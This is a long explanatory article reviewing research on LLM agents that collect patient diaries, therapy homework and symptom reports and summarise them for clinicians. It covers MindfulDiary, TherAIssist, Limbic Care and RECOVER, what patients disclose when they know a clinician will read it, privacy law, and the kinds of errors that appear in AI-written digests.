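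The third worry was that patients with delusions could reread old entries and take them as confirmation. An LLM's summary might make this worse by setting out a false belief clearly and calmly. The study cannot show whether this happens, because it excluded anyone with a history of psychosis.

### Keeping the patients safe

Kim and colleagues took more precautions than an ordinary clinic could probably manage. Before the main study, five psychiatrists and three clinical psychologists played patients and dropped subtle hints about suicide to test how the agent reacted. Five hospital inpatients then tried a version in which their clinician approved or replaced every message before it reached them.

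For the four-week study, psychiatrists screened out people who were unusually impulsive or had specific intentions to harm themselves. The app checked again before each conversation. If a patient reported a recent suicide attempt, or scored moderate or higher on the PHQ-9 question about self-harm, the app alerted the psychiatrists and offered calming material instead of the diary. This precaution meant patients could not use the diary on what may have been their worst days, so it has gaps where psychiatrists would most want information.

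During each participant's first week, the researchers watched every conversation live. After that, they reviewed each one within 12 hours and passed anything worrying to psychiatrists on the team. About 6% of all messages belonged to the sensitive topic stage, even after the screening. One participant repeatedly mentioned suicide and self-harm. The team contacted her and suspended her use of the app for three days. She resumed after a psychiatrist had seen her in the clinic. The results therefore reflect the agent and its supervisors together more than the agent alone. A service offering the diary to hundreds of patients would have to decide who reads the alerts at night and how they must respond.

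### TherAIssist

For homework in art therapy, patients make something and then describe it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TherAIssist*, interviewed five art therapists in the United States, Italy and China about what goes wrong. Clients the study calls self-critical are afraid of drawing something "ugly". One client who was supposed to draw her ideal future family scribbled a little and stopped. Clients who do finish a picture may not remember two months later what was going on when they drew it.

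With TherAIssist, the client draws rough shapes using brushes labelled "tree", "cloud" or "human" and describes them to an agent. An image generator turns the shapes and description into a finished picture, which the agent then discusses with the client. The agent follows a list of principles, such as inviting the client to describe the whole work, each with example questions. The therapist can rewrite, add or reorder the principles and questions for each client without programming, and can also set the task and write an opening message.

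Liu and colleagues tried the system for 30 days with the same five therapists and 24 clients. The clients had answered an advert for an online art therapy experience, and the therapists had excluded anyone with a serious mental health condition. The clients practised on their own for two weeks before the first of three weekly online sessions with a therapist. They completed 354 homework sessions, or about 15 each. They spent an average of 11 minutes making a picture and, when they discussed it, another 19 minutes on the conversation. In a quarter of the sessions, they made a picture but didn't discuss it.

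#### Rewriting the agent

The therapists changed the agent to match how they work. Three moved the question about the picture's name to the end, because they had found that clients understand a picture better after talking about it. Another added an opening question about whether the picture had turned out as the client expected.

One therapist rewrote every example question and added one about what the artwork would say if it could speak. A client who had drawn a bed felt that thinking about what it would say to him took him deeper. The therapist also made the agent gentler, with lines such as "If not, I can quietly sit with you". Some clients may find this comforting, although software cannot literally sit with them. Liu and colleagues warn that clients may expect too much of an agent that speaks for their therapist, and may ask it for treatment advice.

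Some of the changes followed the course of therapy. One therapist had a client draw inner "monsters" in the first week and sources of strength in the second. Other therapists added meditation. Clients also noticed the opening messages, and one said hers gave her a deep sense of warmth and made her want to open up.

This freedom makes sense for art therapy, where the therapist wants to understand one person and has no scores to compare, but it would not suit the PHQ-9, whose wording has to stay fixed. The agent could follow the therapist's questions but lacked the therapist's sense of when to stop. One client said it responded to his feelings with formulaic questions about the reasons behind everything, and a therapist complained that it carried on when clients were plainly reluctant.

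#### Using the history in sessions

For each homework session, therapists could see the picture, how the client made it, the full conversation and an LLM's summary. They used this material mostly to find topics to discuss. One client drew two people about to part on opposite sides of a bridge but did not mention it in her session. Her therapist had noticed from the homework that the bridge made the client sad, so she asked about it. The summary showed that another client kept drawing dark clouds. A third made three pictures in one day and, when her therapist asked why, began to talk about pressure at work.

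Therapists could also use the history in treatment. During one online session, a client drew a fire to express her anger about her family and did not know how to put it out. The therapist brought up a picture of a dog from her homework, which would not have been possible with a paper drawing left at home, and asked whether it made her feel any better. The client said this was when she realised that some things in her life could still give her positive energy.

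The records preserved moods that had passed by the time of the appointment. One client made a picture while he was furious but was calm by his next session. Without the picture, his therapist would have had to rely on the client's memory of the anger. The therapists still missed facial expressions, voice and gestures, much as the psychiatrists in the MindfulDiary study missed tone.

Liu and colleagues instructed the LLM to describe the homework without interpreting it, and to suggest questions a novice therapist might ask. But in one summary it wrote that a picture of summer and a "canned universe" expressed the client's wish to escape reality. The therapist called this misleading. She could tell because she knew the client and could look at the picture and the conversation.

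Some of the material came from the image generator rather than the client. One client planned a scene with clocks but got flower baskets instead, and he decided that they might stand for what time brings. This may have been a useful thought, but the therapist would need to know that he never chose the flowers. Another therapist noticed that some clients kept regenerating a picture while others accepted the first result, and took this as a clue to their attitude to life. That seems a lot to infer, because the generator often failed to draw what people wanted, and a client who tries several times may just want a better picture.

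Therapists also had a lot of homework to review. A therapist with five clients would have received about 74 homework sessions in the month. One therapist said the summaries saved her some time, but she was now reviewing so much homework that it still took considerable effort. TheraTrack, a dashboard that Wang and colleagues built for therapists, addresses the same problem.

### Limbic Care in the NHS

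The MindfulDiary and TherAIssist studies had no comparison groups, and neither paper reports whether symptoms improved. Kim and colleagues collected depression and anxiety scores but left them out of their paper. An English study of a commercial app, Limbic Care, includes both a comparison and symptom scores. It took place in NHS Talking Therapies, the health service's programme of psychological treatment for anxiety and depression.

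In *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* (2025), Habicht, Dina and colleagues followed 244 patients in 11 online CBT groups that started between October 2023 and January 2024. Therapists assigned exercises between sessions, such as reframing a negative thought. All the patients could do these with Limbic Care, which used GPT-4 to talk them through each exercise, and 150 did. The other 94 used ordinary worksheets. Everyone had access to the same group sessions.

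The results look impressive. They rely on the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7, a similar questionnaire with seven questions about anxiety and a maximum score of 21.

| Outcome | Meaning | App users compared with worksheet users |
|---|---|---|
| Missed sessions | Share of sessions that the patient cancelled at the last minute or did not attend | 15 percentage points lower |
| Dropout | Patient left before the end of treatment | 23 points lower |
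| Reliable improvement | PHQ-9 fell by at least 6, or GAD-7 by at least 4 | 21 points higher |
| Recovery | Patient started with scores high enough to count as a clinical case (PHQ-9 of 10 or more, or GAD-7 of 8 or more) and finished below that level | 25 points higher |
| Reliable recovery | Both reliable improvement and recovery | 21 points higher |

However, patients chose whether to use the app. Those who downloaded it were probably more motivated than those who did not, and motivated patients attend more sessions anyway. Habicht and colleagues adjusted for the patients' initial symptoms, sex and sexuality, but they had no measure of motivation. Therapists also introduced the app during the first session, so a patient who had already decided not to come back had little reason to download it, and would then have counted as a dropout among the worksheet users.

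Figures that Limbic's researchers used to plan a later trial give some indication of how much this might matter. They compared 147 NHS patients who had logged in to the app with 93 who had not. All had completed at least two treatment appointments, which excludes the patients who dropped out earliest. The gap in missed appointments was about 6%, and the change in anxiety scores differed by 0.8 points between the groups. These results are much less striking than those in the published study, but the patients may not be the same ones, so the comparison is only a rough check.

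Patients who completed more exercises in the app also did better. This is weak evidence that the app caused their recovery, since a patient who drops out in week two has less time to complete exercises. The share of users active in the app fell from 79% in the first week to 42% in the fourth and 19% in the sixth.

Limbic funded the study and employs four of its seven authors, who also own shares in the company. Two more are paid consultants, one of whom also owns shares. The seventh works for Everyturn Mental Health, which ran the five services where the study took place. The authors disclose their ties to Limbic and call for a randomised trial. They estimate that the app creates £228 of value per patient, but only by assuming that it caused the whole difference in reliable recovery.

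It is also unclear whether the therapists learned anything from the app. Therapists in the MindfulDiary and TherAIssist studies could read everything from summaries to individual messages. Habicht and colleagues say that therapists assigned the exercises and the company monitored the conversations, but they describe no digest or screen that showed therapists what a patient had done. Even if Limbic Care caused every recovery in the table, this would show the value of the conversations but not of a digest.

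### A randomised trial without therapists

Limbic's researchers later ran a randomised trial, *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 540 American adults who had symptoms of anxiety or depression and were not seeing a therapist. For six weeks, 322 had the app and the rest had a digital workbook with the same CBT exercises. The researchers paid participants to complete surveys but not to use either product.

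People opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long in it. Because they were randomly assigned to one or the other, this is good evidence that an agent holds people's attention better than a document does. But anxiety and depression improved by about the same amount in both groups. Anxiety fell more among people who chose the app's guided sessions, which work through a problem and then suggest an exercise, but these people were again self-selected.

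The trial makes it harder to assume that more time with an agent will lead to fewer symptoms, but it doesn't prove that the NHS result was spurious. The trial's participants had milder depression on average, and they had no therapist to ask them about the exercises, a follow-up that may be what makes homework effective. Limbic has since studied the app with NHS therapy patients too. In *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, the company says that study relates recovery to natural variation in how people used the app, so self-selection remains a problem.

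### Testing the digest on its own

Patients who talk to an agent every evening may feel better because putting a bad day into words helps, even if nobody reads what they said. The agent's suggestions may also help, as may knowing that a therapist is taking an interest. To measure what the summaries add, researchers could have every patient use the agent and choose at random which therapists receive the summaries. No trial published by early December 2026 appears to have done this.

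The closest study is a trial of a dashboard without a chat agent. Psychiatry clinics at Johns Hopkins and the Kennedy Krieger Institute gave some clinicians information about their patients' activity on social media and messaging platforms before appointments. The other patients received their usual treatment. According to the protocol, *Testing a Dashboard Intervention for Tracking Digital Social Media Activity*, the researchers expected the information to improve the conversation and, through it, the patient's health. The comparison is useful because, with no agent for patients to talk to, the main difference between the groups was what their clinicians knew.

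*Dashboard Intervention for Tracking Digital Social Media Activity in the Clinical Care* reported the results in November 2025. Clinicians and patients tended to talk more about the patients' online lives, and the dashboard did not harm their relationship, but the researchers found no evidence that it significantly improved outcomes. A record of online activity is much less informative than a diary, and a psychiatrist would learn more from the student's account of her friends than from a chart of her messages. Still, the extra discussion in this trial brought no clear benefit to patients, which is a reason for caution about MindfulDiary and TherAIssist, where the evidence consists largely of clinicians saying that the material gave them more to talk about.

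Patients and therapists may not be very enthusiastic about such summaries either. In a separate trial, both received regular summaries of the patient's social media posts, phone use and online searches to discuss in therapy. *Integrating Patient-Generated Digital Data Into Mental Health Therapy* reports that, of the 56 patients and 44 therapists surveyed afterwards, about half called the experience positive and the other half were neutral.

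Trials of larger packages cannot show how much worksheets add to the therapist's own work. INTERACT, for example, tested a package similar to the earlier Bristol platform, combining CBT by instant message with online worksheets that patients could use during and between sessions. It recruited 451 adults with depression from 67 general practices. Bristol BRC's *Novel delivery of therapist-led online CBT helps people with depression* reports that the treatment worked, but that result is for the whole package, which had no AI agent.

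A European project called IMMERSE may come closer. Patients use its phone app to record their mood, symptoms and activities during the day, and a dashboard turns their answers into reports for them and their clinicians, according to *Preferences for an Experience Sampling Method–Based Tool*, an interview study from the project's first phase. *Strategies, processes, outcomes, and costs of implementing experience sampling-based monitoring* (Reininghaus, Schwannauer and colleagues, 2024) sets out a plan to test this in routine mental health care in Belgium, Germany, Scotland and Slovakia. The app uses questionnaires, whereas MindfulDiary uses conversation. The project does not seem to have published results on patient outcomes yet.

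## What patients say when a clinician will read it

Diaries and intake conversations are useful only if patients are candid, and an agent could plausibly make them more or less so. Ruth may find it easier to type that she skips her tablets than to tell a doctor who might look disappointed. But she knows the doctor will read what she types before Thursday, so she may soften her account or leave part of it out.

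Both expectations could be right, because patients have several reasons to open up to a machine. Some of these, such as having time to find the right words, still apply when a clinician will read the answers later, but patients can no longer believe that nobody will know what they said.

### Believing that nobody is watching

The best-known experiment, *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014), predates LLMs. It recruited 239 adults through Craigslist for a health interview with an animated woman on a screen, who asked easy questions first, then questions about symptoms such as poor sleep. The researchers told some participants that a computer program was running the interview, and the others that a colleague in another room was controlling the character and could see and hear them. A person actually controlled some of the interviews in both groups, so the researchers could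 separate the effect of the belief from the effect of the conversation's quality.

People who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of being judged than those who believed a person was controlling it, with average scores of 16.5 and 18.6. They also did less to present themselves in a good light. Whether a person was actually in control made no difference to either result. One participant who knew someone was listening said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

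The effect was modest. The paper gives the difference in fear as 0.75 standard deviations, but calculating it from the published averages and standard errors gives about half that. The researchers also left more than a third of the participants out of the analysis, many because they did not believe what they were told about who was in control.

Gratch and colleagues measured how people felt about disclosing but did not count what they disclosed. Lucas and colleagues published a journal article on the research in the same year, which USC Today described as the first empirical evidence that virtual humans can make patients more willing to disclose personal information in a clinical setting. Greater willingness does not necessarily mean that the patient's history will contain more information.

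Neither group was in Ruth's position, since nobody is watching her type but her doctor will read the result. An older survey technique that Gratch and colleagues describe comes closer. The interviewer asks a question aloud, and the respondent writes the answer on a separate sheet and seals it in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way, even though they know someone will open the envelope. This suggests that much of an agent's benefit could remain even when a clinician will read the answers. However, whoever opens the envelope will probably never meet the respondent, whereas Ruth will see her doctor in two days.

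### Handing the answers to a psychiatrist

*Designing a Chatbot as a Mediator for Promoting Deep Self-Disclosure* (Lee, Yamashita and Huang, 2020) reports a study that involved a psychiatrist in students' conversations with a chatbot. *Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change* (Lee, 2021) describes the study at greater length. Forty-seven university students in Japan, none of them in therapy, chatted with a scripted chatbot every day for four weeks. The chatbot asked about their mood and their day and, on alternate days, about sensitive subjects such as family, money and depression.

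After three weeks, the chatbot introduced Dr Yamamoto, a local psychiatrist. It went back over each student's earlier answers and asked whether to share them with him. Students could edit an answer before sharing it, or withhold it. Of the chatbot's three versions, one made no small talk, one made small talk but revealed little about itself, and one told detailed stories, some mentioning Dr Yamamoto, about its supposed feelings and past.

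| What students did with their earlier answers | No small talk | Small talk, little personal detail | Small talk with personal stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared with the psychiatrist | 91.7% | 91.4% | 93.0% |
| Kept back | 8.3% | 8.6% | 7.0% |
| Cut something before sharing | 19% | 8% | 6% |
| Added or clarified something | 8% | 10% | 14% |

Students shared more than 90% of their answers whichever version they used. Raters also scored how deeply the students revealed information, thoughts and feelings, and the average scores did not change significantly once the psychiatrist was involved.

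Even if the average stays the same, a student can leave out exactly what a psychiatrist would want to know. One student told the chatbot that his professor had threatened to withhold a grade unless he worked like "a robot with no rest", and that he felt exhausted. In the version for Dr Yamamoto, he wrote only that he had experienced academic harassment, reported it and received some advice. Most of the students who made such cuts kept the facts and removed the feelings, which is a serious loss if the reader is trying to assess depression.

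Some students left out details because they thought the doctor did not need them or because they found them too private. Others didn't want to speak badly of their parents or friends. Students who added material mostly wanted to help the doctor understand.

The chatbot's stories seem to have made students trust the psychiatrist more. Students who got the stories rated their trust in him at 6.1 out of 7, compared with 5.0 in the group without small talk. The stories also made his name familiar, so it is unclear whether the chatbot's openness or the repeated mentions raised trust. Each group had only about 16 students, so a few who edited heavily could account for the gap in cuts.

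The study does not quite test whether people hold back when they know that a clinician will read their words. The students answered the sensitive questions before they knew that the chatbot would ask to share their answers with a psychiatrist, and agreeing to share an old answer may be easier than writing a new one for him. Their journal entries stayed about as revealing after the psychiatrist was introduced, but these covered everyday events. The students also knew from the start that the research team would see everything. They were paid $185, had no urgent mental health problems, and had less to lose than a patient who is hiding how much he drinks.

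Six students who heard the stories were surprised when the chatbot asked to share their answers. One said she felt offended at first, because "I thought the conversation was only between the chatbot and me". The version with the stories drew out the most feeling, but it also left some students with the wrong idea of who might read their answers. A clinic could avoid this by telling patients, before the first question, who will read what they write.

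### Studies with language models

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have repeated either experiment with an LLM agent that reports to the patient's own clinician. *A Conditional Companion* (2026), an interview study of people with mental health disorders, covers part of the question. One participant had "actively withheld information" from their therapist but felt freer with ChatGPT, and another found it easier to raise sexual anxiety with an LLM than with a therapist or GP. These conversations were not going to be shared with a clinician, so they show what patients may be holding back, but not whether they would tell an agent that passes it on.

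One participant in the same study gave a different reason for preferring an LLM: typing made it easier to find the words. More than 80% of Lee's students found sensitive questions easier with the chatbot, and some also mentioned having more time to think. Patients should still have this advantage when a clinician will read their answers. They should also still benefit from not having a face to watch, which matters to patients who fall silent when a doctor frowns.

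Making the agent seem more human may help less than Lee's results suggest. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, people felt closer to an AI than to a human partner after exchanging personal answers, but only if the researchers had labelled the AI as human, which a clinic can't honestly do. Building rapport also carries a risk. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) warns that artificial rapport can encourage increasingly sensitive disclosures. Patients may later regret some of these, particularly if they are in a medical record.

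Healthcare may also differ from the laboratory. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* cites research suggesting that, when the stakes are high, distrust of algorithms can outweigh the relief of not facing a person. Pilot studies of LLM agents provide little evidence on this because people usually monitor the conversations for safety. For example, researchers read MindfulDiary conversations live during the first week, and a physician watched every conversation with AMIE. Patients who knew they were being monitored were in a situation closer to that of Gratch's participants who had a listener in the next room.

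A better test would give all patients the same agent, send only a random half of the transcripts to their doctors, and tell each patient which half they were in. Comparing their answers with pharmacy records or blood tests would show whether any extra disclosures were true.

### The agent's words in the patient's story

An agent can also change how patients describe their illness. In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked 25 patients in China to keep a four-week diary of how they used LLMs alongside their medical care. The patients submitted 587 entries about consulting an LLM, a clinician or both. They used consumer products such as Doubao and DeepSeek, and no clinic received the conversations.

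Eighteen of them said LLMs had helped them prepare what to tell a doctor. One woman learned to describe how the fluid from her surgical wound was changing. Another began checking her vaginal discharge every day with a cotton swab, after an LLM suggested noting its colour and texture. Their doctors got details they might not otherwise have had.

The influence is harder to judge when an LLM supplies the symptoms. A woman with ear trouble read in an LLM's answer that a middle-ear infection typically causes discharge and buzzing or muffled sounds, and she began to think she had one. When she raised it with her doctor, he asked if she was sure she had heard a popping sound. She said yes, and he examined her again and confirmed the diagnosis. The LLM's answer may have helped her notice something real, or it may have given her symptoms to report. Her doctor could check by looking in her ear, but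 doctors have no such check for migraine or low mood.

Cao and colleagues warn that a flawed LLM analysis could lead a patient to stress irrelevant details and omit critical ones. They did not interview the doctors or compare what patients told them with an independent history, so the study cannot show how often this happens. The participants were unusually comfortable with AI, all but one were 30 or younger, and nearly all had degrees. The researchers had excluded ten others whose diaries were too brief or irrelevant.

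A clinic's agent has a more direct influence, because its words can end up in the digest. Suppose a man types that his chest "feels funny". The agent asks whether he means pressure, burning or fluttering, and he picks pressure because it seems nearest. The digest then lists "chest pressure", which makes many doctors think of the heart. Much the same happened to the MindfulDiary patient who agreed that studying was an investment. It would be safer if the agent asked the man to describe the feeling before offering options, and if the digest kept the word "funny" beside the option he chose.

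### Writing for the doctor

Patients sometimes choose what to say based on the effect it will have. The MindfulDiary participant who asked his psychiatrist whether he had seen the entries clearly had a reader in mind. Gratch and colleagues give the example of a cancer patient who hides her side effects because she fears her oncologist will reduce the radiation dose. American service members have reason to be cautious when they fill in a health form after deployment, because a positive screen for a mental health condition goes into their military record and may affect future postings or security clearances. For patients like these, it makes little difference whether a person or a program asks the question.

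Other patients may exaggerate, perhaps because a doctor has dismissed them before. They can do this face to face too, but a clinician reading a summary can't use their tone or expression to judge whether they are exaggerating. Repeated conversations may not solve the problem. Gratch and colleagues cite a study in which patients gave an animated agent increasingly flattering answers over time, while answers to a text-based system became less flattering. This is a reason to prefer plain text for weekly check-ins, though a single study is weak evidence.

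Patients can also use LLMs to plan what they say to clinicians. One of Cao's participants wrote that she had learned from an LLM how to steer a doctor towards a more definite answer. A patient could use an LLM in the same way to answer a clinic's agent, and the doctor would then be reading a summary of text that another LLM had written.

### Would people use one?

Surveys show that most people would accept being questioned by an agent, at least in principle. *Acceptance of Medical History-Taking Supported by Artificial Intelligence and Chatbots* (Haug, Currle and Weber, 2026) surveyed about 1,000 people aged 18 to 74 in Germany in November 2024 and a new sample of the same size a year later.

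| View of a chatbot that takes medical histories | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Could well imagine using it at the doctor's office | About two-thirds | 64% |
| Could well imagine using it at home before the visit | 59% | 59% |
| In favour of storing the answers in their electronic health record | 73% | 75% |

Approval was slightly lower for use at home, where patients would use most intake agents. Haug and colleagues suggest that people may dislike having to use their own devices or being unable to ask staff for help. Nearly a quarter of respondents could hardly imagine using a chatbot at home, or could not imagine it at all. A clinic that introduces one will therefore need another way to take such patients' histories.

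Most respondents had never tried what they were judging. In 2025, 39% had entered their medical history on a device at a doctor's office, and about a fifth of those, or roughly 8% of everyone surveyed, said a chatbot or other AI had been involved. The survey was also online and left out people over 74, many of whom see doctors often and do not use the internet.

On average, respondents worried about data protection and security. But in the 2025 data, concern about data protection did not significantly predict whether they would use the chatbot once the researchers accounted for other attitudes. The strongest predictor was whether they thought the chatbot would be practical. Worried patients who use it may still withhold information. For example, someone may complete the conversation to keep an appointment but not mention their drinking.

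Patients with a serious illness may want more control over what happens to their answers. For *Patients' and Health Care Professionals' Expectations of Virtual Therapeutic Agents* (2025), Immel, Hilpert and colleagues interviewed 20 inpatients with depression about a virtual assistant that would support them after discharge, and sent a web questionnaire to 30 professionals, mostly social workers and psychotherapists. Both groups liked the idea of the assistant monitoring patients' health, but some patients wanted to discuss certain subjects only with a person. One said, "For many topics I would need a person."

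The professionals thought that the assistant should normally get the patient's permission before contacting a therapist, and that patient and therapist should agree in advance on when it would do so. One patient was in favour of letting it tell the therapist without consent, and one was against. Three more wanted it to ask several times before acting. These numbers are far too small to show what patients in general want, but they suggest asking each patient what they want before a crisis.

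Immel and colleagues also promised the patients that their therapists would not see what they said in the interviews. This is a sensible way to get frank opinions, but an agent that reports to the therapist cannot make that promise.

### Who reads it and what patients can take back

Before Ruth answers the first question, she should know whether only her doctor will read her answers or whether nurses, reception staff and the software company can too. She should also know whether they will see a summary or all forty messages. Ochsner partly answers these questions on Mia's patient page, where it states that the care team receives a summary after every conversation.

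Privacy law sets minimum requirements for handling health data. In the United States, the main law is HIPAA, which covers most healthcare providers, health insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them. In the European Union, it is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives health data special protection.

| Question | HIPAA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Can the treating clinician read the answers without separate consent? | Yes, for treatment | Usually, if care requires it and the clinician has a duty of secrecy; national law may add conditions |
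| What must the clinic tell patients? | How it generally uses and shares health information | Why it collects the data, who or what kinds of people receive it, and how long it keeps it or how it decides |
| Can patients see and correct the data? | They can get copies of records used in decisions about them and request corrections, which the provider can refuse if the record is accurate and complete | They can get a copy and have inaccurate data corrected |
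| How long can the clinic keep it? | HIPAA sets no period for medical records; state laws often do | No longer than necessary; national laws often set a period for medical records |

The first row may surprise patients who think the "I agree" button protects them, because in many cases the clinic could lawfully pass the transcript to their doctor even if they hadn't clicked it. HIPAA gives extra protection to psychotherapy notes, but an agent's transcript would probably not qualify, because the term covers only a mental health professional's own notes on a counselling session, kept separate from the rest of the record.

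HIPAA usually doesn't cover what a patient tells a consumer chatbot while preparing for an appointment. The chatbot may also keep this information, and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examines what happens to health disclosures in ChatGPT's memory after the conversation ends. People used to telling such a chatbot everything may not notice that different people read what they tell a clinic's agent, and that different rules apply to it.

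Neither law requires a clinic to let patients revise their answers before a clinician sees them, so whether they can depends on the design. The Bristol therapy platform let patients choose which completed worksheets to share. MindfulDiary let them edit the diary entry, but the psychiatrist could still open the conversation behind it. A patient who deleted a sentence from the entry might wrongly think that the psychiatrist could no longer read it. If clinicians can still open the full conversation, the edit screen should make that clear.

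When a patient edits their answers, the clinician may see a tidier account than the one the patient first gave. Lee suggests marking when and where a patient changed an answer. A psychiatrist could then see that a description of last week's mood dates from today, but a mark on a deleted passage would also reveal that the patient had deleted something. Patients could reasonably want to correct a mistake without having to explain it.

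More people can read a patient's answers if they are stored in a shared medical record. Since January 2025, German patients with statutory health insurance have had an electronic record unless they opted out, and they can decide which data it holds. According to Haug and colleagues, medical histories are not yet among the standard contents, but there are plans to include them. Three-quarters of respondents liked the idea of storing a chatbot's questions and answers there. They might feel differently about particular answers. For example, a woman who tells her psychiatrist about an affair may not want her dermatologist to read about it.

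## How a conversation becomes a digest, and what is lost

Before Ruth's doctor reads anything, an LLM has cut forty messages down to five lines. A transcript only has to be faithful to the patient's words, but a digest also requires a judgement about which of them matter clinically. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, makes the same distinction about clinical notes. The work has five steps, which a developer can put into one prompt or split between several:

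1. Select the statements that matter. Ruth's swollen ankles stay in, and any remark about the weather comes out.
2. Map each statement to a field, such as side effects or missed tablets. If the field for missed tablets accepts only "yes" or "no", her reason for skipping them disappears here.
3. Compare the answers with earlier conversations, so that the doctor can see what is new, better or worse.
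4. Write the text.
5. Link each claim to the messages behind it, so that the doctor can check it.

Later steps can't easily correct mistakes made in earlier ones. If the model drops the mention of ibuprofen at the first step, the doctor won't read about it even if the other four steps work perfectly.

### Ruth's second conversation

Suppose the agent texts Ruth three weeks after her appointment to ask how she is getting on with indapamide. The table shows her answers beside an accurate digest and a faulty one. In a working system, each line of the digest would link to the message number on the left.

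| Message | Topic | Ruth's answer | Accurate digest | Faulty digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home readings | "Mostly 138 over 84" | Mostly 138/84; around 150/90 before the change of tablet | Mostly 138/84 |
| 2 | Missed tablets | "None since I changed" | None since the change; used to skip them on work days | None |
| 3 | New symptoms | "A bit dizzy getting up, three times since Sunday" | "A bit dizzy" on getting up, three times since Sunday | Severe dizziness for three weeks |
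| 4 | Falls | "No, I haven't fallen" | No falls | Has fallen |
| 5 | Painkillers | "Paracetamol, but ibuprofen twice when my knee was bad" | Paracetamol; ibuprofen twice for knee pain | Paracetamol |
| 6 | Anything else | "It's fine, I suppose. Fed up with all these tablets" | "Fed up with all these tablets" | Happy with treatment |
| None | Muscle cramps | The agent did not ask | Not asked | No cramps |

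The faulty digest is shorter and reads just as well. It omits the ibuprofen, which is serious because ibuprofen can harm the kidneys when someone takes it with indapamide. "No cramps" is a fabrication, because nobody asked Ruth about cramps. She may well have none, but cramps can be a sign that indapamide has lowered her potassium.

The line about dizziness turns a bit of dizziness since Sunday into three weeks of severe dizziness. The next line drops a negation, so a patient who has not fallen appears to have fallen. The last line, "Happy with treatment", leaves out the tone of Ruth's answer, which was a warning because she has skipped tablets before and is getting tired of them.

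Researchers have found errors like these in real tools, although those tools summarised medical records or consultations rather than conversations with an agent. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a summary of a patient's record described moderate narrowing of a heart valve as severe. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* includes a summary that reported a negative examination as positive. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, which used simulated medication histories, an AI scribe recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies.

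Lost tone is harder to measure. In *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, psychologists rated AI-written notes lower on succinctness than physicians did. This may be because concise notes drop the narrative detail that psychologists want, but the sample was small.

### RECOVER

*RECOVER* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) prints its system's prompts in full, which makes the steps easier to follow. The system is a voice agent for people who have gone home after surgery for gastrointestinal cancer, when an infection or a leak from the join in the gut can become life-threatening within days. Ziqi Yang, the first author, also led the work on Talk2Care, which used the same kind of smart speaker.

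#### What the clinicians changed

The researchers interviewed five patients and held seven half-hour design sessions with three doctors and two patient coordinators. The staff settled on 13 questions over two months and nine major revisions. These cover breathing, fever, black stools, pain, wound drainage, daily activities, consciousness, constipation or vomiting, diarrhoea, eating and drinking, leg swelling, mood, and anything else.

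The staff also rejected the researchers' plan to use red, yellow and green to show how severe a symptom was. They wanted colour to show how urgently someone should look at it, because stoic patients describe serious breathlessness as manageable. RECOVER therefore marks any difficulty breathing red, even if the patient rates it 1 out of 10, and shows the patient's rating separately. This rule protects patients who play down their symptoms, but it also gives staff more red marks to review.

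They also objected to the agent reassuring patients. An early version told a patient that more frequent bowel movements weren't necessarily a cause for concern, which one coordinator called "scary, even!" The final prompt forbids the agent from assessing symptoms or giving medical instructions.

#### Three modules

| Module | What it receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The 13 questions, today's conversation, and symptoms and summaries from earlier days | The agent's next question or reply |
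| Information extraction | Today's transcript | For each symptom, "not discussed", "no" or "yes", a rating out of 10 where relevant, and the messages about it |
| Summarisation | The symptoms marked "yes" and the messages about them | One-sentence summaries, each with its message numbers |

All three use an LLM, and GPT-4o runs the conversation. In early tests, the model often took "I'm feeling great" as an answer to every question. Yang and colleagues therefore made it write out the status of all 13 questions before each reply, and count a question as finished only after an explicit answer. In simulated conversations with a patient who reported no notable discomfort, this raised the share of topics that GPT-4o covered from 56% to 94%. The digest also benefits, because an entry such as "no fever" is then based on something the patient said.

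Earlier summaries help the agent ask whether last week's stomach pain has improved. They can also carry mistakes into later conversations. If Monday's summary wrongly records a fever, the agent may ask on Tuesday how the fever is, and a confused patient may answer as if they had one.

The extraction module does most of the selecting and mapping. Staff see its results as a row of coloured dots, and clicking a dot opens the messages behind it. The summarisation module then covers only symptoms that the patient reported, which keeps the summary short but makes it depend on correct extraction. If the extraction module marks a real fever as "no", the dot turns green and the summary leaves the fever out.

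The summarisation prompt calls for a sentence "emphasizing the severity and any critical actions recommended or taken", although the agent must not recommend anything. A model following this instruction could invent an action. One of the prompt's example sentences refers to urgent conversations about severe pain that needs immediate attention. In the paper's sample conversation, the patient says the pain began about 12 hours ago, rates it 8 out of 10, and reports taking Tylenol with codeine. A nurse would need those details, but a summary in the style of the example sentence would omit them all.

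#### How well it worked

Two patient coordinators, a doctor and a clinical researcher tried the dashboard with one prepared case. They gave it an average usability score of 93.75 out of 100, and all four strongly agreed that the summary was correct. One objected to the word "discussion" in the summaries and preferred "patient reported", so that staff could tell the agent's conversations from their own.

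Five patients who had helped with the design gave the agent an average score of 85. They first imagined contacting their clinicians, then recalled filling in a questionnaire, and finally spoke to the agent. Some reported more to the agent, but they all used it last, as in the Talk2Care study.

Fifteen more patients were then asked to talk to RECOVER once a day for 15 days after surgery. Two annotators checked 200 random turns from these conversations for hallucinations, misunderstandings and medical assessments, and found none. This is encouraging, but finding none in 200 turns is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.5%. The annotators checked what the agent said to patients, not the digests it wrote for staff, so the evidence that the digests are accurate consists of four people's opinions about one prepared case.

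### How often summaries are wrong

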